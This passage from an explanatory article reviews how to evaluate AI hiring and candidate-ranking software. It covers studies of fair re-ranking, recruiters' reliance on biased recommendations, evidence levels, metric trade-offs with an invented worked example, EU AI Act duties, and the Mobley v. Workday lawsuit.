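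Job sites can also give job seekers the information to avoid crowded vacancies themselves. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports field experiments in which a site showed which vacancies had few or no applicants. Applications to those vacancies rose by 0.9% to 6.4%. These increases are modest, but the site could produce them without changing its ranking.

### Employers who see a fairer list

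When software ranks candidates for recruiters, the outcome also depends on how recruiters use the ranking. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) tested whether LinkedIn's re-ranking rule, which keeps each group close to a target share throughout the list, leads to more balanced choices. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju asked 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each person saw three lists of ten candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, and chose four from each list in order of preference.

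The original lists each had seven men and three women, though some participants saw versions with the genders swapped. Participants were also randomly assigned to see the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, in a random order, or re-ranked with a target of 42% women. The table shows the percentage of choices from the original lists that went to women.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit, random, re-ranked | All four choices: TaskRabbit, random, re-ranked |
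|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3, 22.0, 27.7 | 23.3, 27.3, 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6, 22.3, 28.7 | 29.9, 30.5, 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7, 24.5, 27.8 | 28.5, 31.3, 32.9 |

Re-ranking made women much more likely to be the first choice, which matters most to an employer who hires one person. It changed the four choices overall by only 2.5 to 5.2 points. A random order produced between half and two-thirds of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order. The researchers had deliberately picked lists with most of the women near the bottom, and re-ranking would do less for a more balanced list.

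Re-ranking worked best when the women's profiles resembled the men's, and less well when the men had completed many more tasks. When women already had the better profiles, participants often chose them regardless of ranking order. Some participants said they knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another, which an evaluator would miss by looking only at the average across jobs.

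Participants spent about six minutes on an imaginary decision, with all ten candidates on one screen. The results are good evidence that rank affects choice, but not a forecast of how professional recruiters would choose. *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) used a similar approach, fixing the share of women on each list to separate the participants' own bias from the software's. According to Sühr and colleagues' summary, adding women to the list sometimes corrected the imbalance, but bias persisted for certain jobs.

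### Recruiters who follow the software, and recruiters who don't

Many employers rely on human review to catch biased recommendations. In a survey quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Researchers at the university tested how well such review works with 528 people. Each participant saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one person who lacked the qualifications.

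According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants in an experiment chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations moderately favoured one group, participants followed them. When the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the experiment, adds that biased recommendations could influence people who considered them poor or unimportant. Asking recruiters whether they trust the software therefore doesn't reliably show whether it affects them.

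In a Danish study, recruiters' choices shifted away from the gender imbalance in the software's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search for candidates on behalf of employers. For each vacancy, the software offered 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check them or go straight to a manual search. Names, photos and gender were hidden. The ratios below divide women's selection rate by men's.

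| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if recruiters had contacted those people automatically | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list, in total | 0.85 |
| – from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – from their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest results. The evidence that recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the software alone would have is fairly strong, because the recruiters who checked the list chose from the software's candidates.

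The evidence that checking the list made recruiters fairer is weaker. Recruiters decided when to check it, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's own lists had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked them, and the published averages imply about 0.68 where they didn't. That gap of about 0.03 is nearly as large as the 0.04 gap among the candidates recruiters contacted, so most of the apparent benefit could come from the kinds of jobs involved. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random sample of vacancies.

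The main ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for each job. If most vacancies were in male-dominated fields, a ratio below 1 would not necessarily mean that anyone treated women unfairly. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired.

The two studies gave people very different tasks. The Jobindex recruiters could not see names, had 100 suggestions to choose from, and could search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for alternatives. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw five named candidates and could not search for others. Hiding names and allowing an independent search may explain why the Jobindex recruiters corrected some of the imbalance, but neither study varied those features to test this. Neither study examined disability, which a recruiter may learn about only from a request for accommodation.

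More accurate software can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited more from lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". A new version of the software with a higher nDCG could therefore lead to worse choices, and an evaluator would discover this only by testing the recruiters and the software together.

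## Putting the measures into one protocol and report

Testing recruiters and software together is slow and expensive, so it should come after the checks that can rule out a version of the software in an afternoon. For example, a six-month study of hires will miss applicants shut out by an online test that doesn't work with a screen reader. The order suggested below, which is not a published standard, starts with cheap checks that affect no applicants and ends with slow ones that follow real people.

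| Stage | Question | Measures | Data needed | Who must see the results | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Can everyone use the process, and does the software find qualified people in every group? | Completion with assistive technology; recall at retrieval, filters and top k, including accommodation recall; nDCG; impact ratios; shifts in paired applications | Paid testers; dated vacancies and profiles; expert labels that keep "unknown" separate; paired profiles | Developer, auditor, disabled reviewers | A tester cannot finish, or a result misses a minimum set in advance |
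| Limited trial | Do applicants and employers do better than with the current system? | Applications, replies and interviews by group; accommodations delivered on time; recruiters' choices with and without the software | Random assignment; every list shown; volunteers' accommodation needs, stored separately | Employer, auditor, a named person who can halt the trial | A confirmed access barrier, or a fall in interviews beyond the agreed limit |
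| In use | Do matches become lasting jobs, and do the earlier results still hold? | Hires and retention by group; congestion; complaints; reviewers' corrections; repeats of the pre-release tests | Outcomes over a fixed period; a log of versions, filters and settings | Employer, auditor, regulator on request; job seekers, in a public summary | A repeated test misses its minimum, and the employer returns to the previous version |

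The developer and the employer should agree on the minimum for each measure before anyone sees a score, because someone who already knows that recall is 0.68 can easily think of reasons for setting the minimum at 0.65.

Before release, the evaluator also checks whether scores and rankings are stable, which takes only a few hours. The evaluator scores the same resume in two file formats, then adds unrelated candidates to the pool and sees whether the original candidates change order. A score that depends on the file format is poor evidence about a person, though a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Zhao and Wei cite an audit of two commercial personality-prediction systems, with 94 participants, in which results changed materially with the file format, the source of the text, an embedded link or the passage of time.

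A limited trial will include few people with any particular need. Suppose 60 applicants use assistive technology and all of them finish the test. When nobody out of n people fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which here is 5%, so the test could still shut out one such applicant in 20. The trial should stop at the first confirmed failure, because one case is enough to act on without estimating a rate.

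Once the software is in use, the evaluator should repeat the pre-release tests whenever the developer changes the model or an employer changes a filter. This requires good records, and Zhao and Wei propose logging the candidate pool, the filters, the evidence for each requirement, the software version, the proposed action, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. They say the design still needs testing and suggest comparing it with ordinary review, with both sets of reviewers given the same amount of time.

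### What each kind of evidence can support

A developer who has completed only the first stage can't claim that the software helps people find work. Zhao and Wei match each of six kinds of evidence, numbered L1 to L6, to the strongest claim it can support. The last column applies their mapping to the clerk's search.

| Level | What the evaluator examines | Evidence needed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
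| L1 | A field or document | Correct extraction, traced to its source, with serious errors counted separately | The software reads resumes accurately |
| L2 | A candidate–job pair | A defined label, error rates by group, and a way to decline uncertain cases | It predicts which pairs experts would call a match |
| L3 | A ranked list | Recall over the full pool, independent relevance judgments, stable order | It puts suitable clerks where the recruiter will see them |
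| L4 | A candidate's case | Evidence for each requirement, expert review, proof that the assessment relates to the job, adverse-impact analysis | Its assessment is a sound basis for selecting a clerk |
| L5 | A whole workflow | Logged actions, verified results, costs, permissions, human corrections | It carries out the search reliably and within its authority |
| L6 | What happens to people | Offers, starts, performance and retention over a stated period, with missing outcomes accounted for | People get and keep jobs; with random assignment or another sound causal design, the software is the reason |

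A higher level number means a broader and more consequential claim, not a better study, and evidence at one level doesn't replace evidence at another. In a field experiment that Zhao and Wei describe, a company randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a person or an AI. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications. AI interviews raised the offer rate by 12%, and raised job starts and retention for at least a month by 18% each. This is strong L6 evidence for using AI to conduct interviews at that company. But human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the decisions, so the experiment provides no L4 evidence that software could select the candidates.

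The mapping limits what a team may claim but doesn't set how much evidence a claim needs. Recall belongs to L3 whether it is measured on five vacancies or 5,000. Evaluators still need confidence intervals, and they need to check fairness at every level.

Zhao and Wei also coded 40 representative works for whether they evaluated quality, utility, cost, fairness, privacy and security. None directly evaluated privacy. Evidence about pairs and lists was more developed than evidence about safe workflows, human correction or long-term outcomes. No work established that software could safely make the final employment decision.

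The gap in privacy evidence matters because a system with excellent recall could still mishandle applicants' data. Zhao and Wei report that the UK's data-protection regulator made almost 300 recommendations after auditing recruitment AI providers. The regulator found tools that inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity, collected too much data, or kept data indefinitely.

The review also describes an audit that is an exception to the shortage of evidence from later stages. The audit used about 497,000 records from a public employment agency to follow candidates through seven human and automated stages. Overall results were similar for men and women, but the audit found disparities by age, salary level and combinations of characteristics. It lacked data on qualifications and on employers' later decisions, so it could not establish the cause of the disparities.

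Zhao and Wei chose the 40 works for their contrasts, not at random, and nobody independently repeated the coding. The results show which evidence is missing from this set, but don't estimate how often it is missing across the field.

### Choosing between two systems

Even with complete results, it may be unclear which system is better. Suppose the company that makes the clerk's software is choosing between two versions. Recruiters invite the first 20 people on each list to apply, and the test set includes 80 people who are qualified with accommodation. The numbers in this example are invented.

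| | System A | System B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG at 20 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Accommodation recall at 20 | 0.55 (44 of 80) | 0.75 (60 of 80) | 0.70 |
| Invited people who apply | 12% | 12% | 10% |

System A orders the list slightly better, but System B finds 16 more of the people who need an accommodation, and its invitations are just as likely as System A's to lead to an application. The application rate comes from a limited trial because the French experiments showed that an offline score can be a poor predictor of how much behaviour changes.

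One way to decide is to combine the measures:

Score = w₁ × nDCG + w₂ × accommodation recall + w₃ × application rate

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.653 | 0.645 | A |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.626 | 0.642 | B |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, after rescaling | 0.600 | 0.200 | A |

In the last row, the better system on each measure gets 1 and the worse gets 0, so the tied application rate does not affect the comparison. Measures are often rescaled because their raw ranges differ, but here rescaling reverses the result with the same weights. Without rescaling, B scores higher whenever the weight on accommodation recall is more than a fifth of the weight on nDCG.

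The argument for a weighted score is that every choice involves trade-offs, and the weights make them visible. The score also rewards improvement beyond the bare minimum. However, it lets a gain for one group offset any loss to another. With the first set of weights, a system with an nDCG of 0.90 and the same application rate would score 0.654, higher than both A and B, even if it found none of the 80 people who need an accommodation.

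Fixed minimums prevent this because System A fails on accommodation recall, and no improvement in nDCG can make up for that. They are also easier to explain to an applicant or a regulator than a difference of 0.008 in a combined score.

However, a minimum sets a sharp cutoff even though the recall estimate is uncertain. A system that finds 56 of the 80 people passes, while one that finds 55 fails. The 95% interval for system B's recall is 0.65 to 0.83, so its true recall could be below 0.70. System A's interval, 0.44 to 0.65, is entirely below the minimum. The company should decide in advance whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach 0.70. If a system's true recall is 0.75, it would take more than 300 test cases for the lower end to reach the minimum.

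Minimums can also keep a worse system in use. If the current software has an accommodation recall of 0.40, rejecting system A and releasing nothing else would leave disabled candidates worse off than releasing A would. The minimum should therefore apply to the current system too, with a deadline for repairing or replacing it.

Here it is better to apply the minimums first and use a weighted score only to choose among the systems that pass. Other benefits can reasonably outweigh small differences in list order, but not a large loss for people who need an accommodation. System B should go on to a larger trial with more test cases to narrow its interval.

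### What readers understand and miss

The people who set weights and minimums need to understand what the numbers mean. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with FairAware, a fairness dashboard they designed with human-resources specialists. It shows how often a job recommender suggests vacancies to different groups, using 10,000 synthetic candidates. Four measures appear separately and in a weighted overall score:

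- The group's suggestion rate compared with the average.
- Its impact ratio.
- Whether similar candidates get the same result.
- Whether a result would change if a characteristic such as gender changed.

The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. After a short tutorial and a questionnaire, they spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. They had to find the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice, set the weights, and investigate what else might have contributed to the bias. They then answered the questionnaire again.

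In the first task, 42 participants named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, and 14 were wrong. The unclear answers usually named the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The median score for understanding the dashboard was only 43% after the tasks, up from 40% before. Participants who found the right group tended to be younger and to spend longer on the task, but they did not understand the dashboard any better than the others.

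Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51). HR employees did no better than job seekers. Seven people named the page about causes as the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for the task it was built for.

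These results show that someone can identify the worst figure on a screen without knowing what it measures. The study didn't compare the dashboard with a written report, so the results don't show that a dashboard is worse. The 43% should be interpreted cautiously because 72% of the marks concerned the weighted score and only 16% directly tested definitions of the measures. Participants used the tool once, online, with nothing at stake. Longer sessions may not cause better answers, because more careful people may both take longer and answer better.

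Specialists can make mistakes too. Verheyden and colleagues define an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but their discussion later describes a high ratio as a sign of unfairness. A report should therefore explain the direction of every ratio where the number appears. Its other requirements follow from the participants' mistakes and from the choice between systems A and B:

1. Name the group and give the counts. "The software suggested the job to 45 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men" is clearer than "gender: 0.75".
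2. Show the separate measures before any combined score, along with the weights, any rescaling and the name of whoever chose them.
3. List the groups the evaluator did not test and the number of people whose group is unknown. FairAware's seven characteristics, for instance, do not include disability.
4. Describe missed people in ordinary words: "System B missed 20 of the 80 people who could do the job with an accommodation."
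5. State the strongest claim the evidence supports, the minimums, and the decision.
6. Keep the definitions next to the results. Many participants went back to the explanations while they worked.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension questions inside the tool. For example, a hiring committee could answer this question before voting on weights: "If the software selected more women and the same number of men, would the women's ratio move towards 1 or away from it?" The answer depends on whether women currently have the lower rate, so readers also need to look at the counts. A wrong answer should lead to an explanation and should not exclude a job seeker from the discussion.

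### What the law requires employers to measure or keep

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI in recruitment and selection as high-risk. It exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but Zhao and Wei explain that the exemption never covers software that profiles people, as candidate-ranking software generally does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for these systems.

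| Date | What applies to hiring software in the EU |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Providers and employers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions |
| 2 August 2026 | Specified systems that interact directly with people must disclose that they are AI |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk recruitment systems begin |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

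From December 2027, a provider (the company that develops or supplies a high-risk system) must keep technical documentation, use test data that meets quality standards, have procedures for finding and correcting bias, and monitor the system after release. Small and medium-sized companies may supply simpler documentation. An employer that uses the system must follow its instructions, assign competent people with the power to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep the logs it controls, and inform affected people where the Act requires it.

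For private employers, these duties apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. An employer that tests such a system only when the law requires it might therefore never do so.

The permission to use sensitive data applies to disability data because health data count as sensitive. The organization must show that the data are strictly necessary and record why other data would not be enough. The European Union states that the provision covering employers does not oblige them to run these checks. Data-protection law already provides safeguards for certain decisions made solely by software, including the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

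The United States has no equivalent single timetable. Under the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact needs evidence that the procedure is valid. New York City also requires bias audits of some tools. An employer with applicants in California or Colorado needs to check those states' current rules on automated decisions, including any duties to keep records or give notice.

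Complying with such rules is different from showing that a system works. The company could supply system A with complete documentation, well-kept logs and a trained reviewer, and the software would still miss 36 of the 80 people who need an accommodation. An employer could also have excellent evidence for system B and still break the law by not giving a required notice.

### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched US lawsuit over hiring software shows why records matter. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, which sells HR software to employers, unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains a July 2024 ruling that a software company can be liable as an "agent" of the employers it serves. The judge was deciding only whether the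 allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue.

Several rulings in 2026 kept the scope of *Mobley v. Workday* broad. In March, Judge Rita Lin held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. In July, Workday failed to get permission to appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In June, the judge allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. The act could therefore apply even to applicants who live elsewhere, and Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct. For a vendor based in California, its own location may matter as well as its customers'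 locations.

The same order let a disability claim go forward. The plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. HR Dive reports that the judge had earlier dismissed the claim but found it stronger after the plaintiff added these allegations. An evaluator could test the allegation with paired applications that differ only in whether they show a period of medical leave, provided the test used the same features and settings as the employer.

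On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. It also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and configure the features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

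Better records could settle part of this dispute. For each application, a log would need to record which features were on, their settings and version, the score, and whether anyone saw the score. Evaluators also need group data, such as age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged contained no ages. Without ages, an evaluator can't calculate an impact ratio for older applicants, however many applications are on file.

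Workday also points out that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because rejection and silence are common results of job applications and the descriptions come from people who joined a lawsuit. A useful comparison would need the rates at which similar applicants for similar jobs advanced with and without the features.

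The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. If the judge rules in March on whether the applicants' situations are similar enough for a group lawsuit, her decision won't show whether the software treats people fairly.
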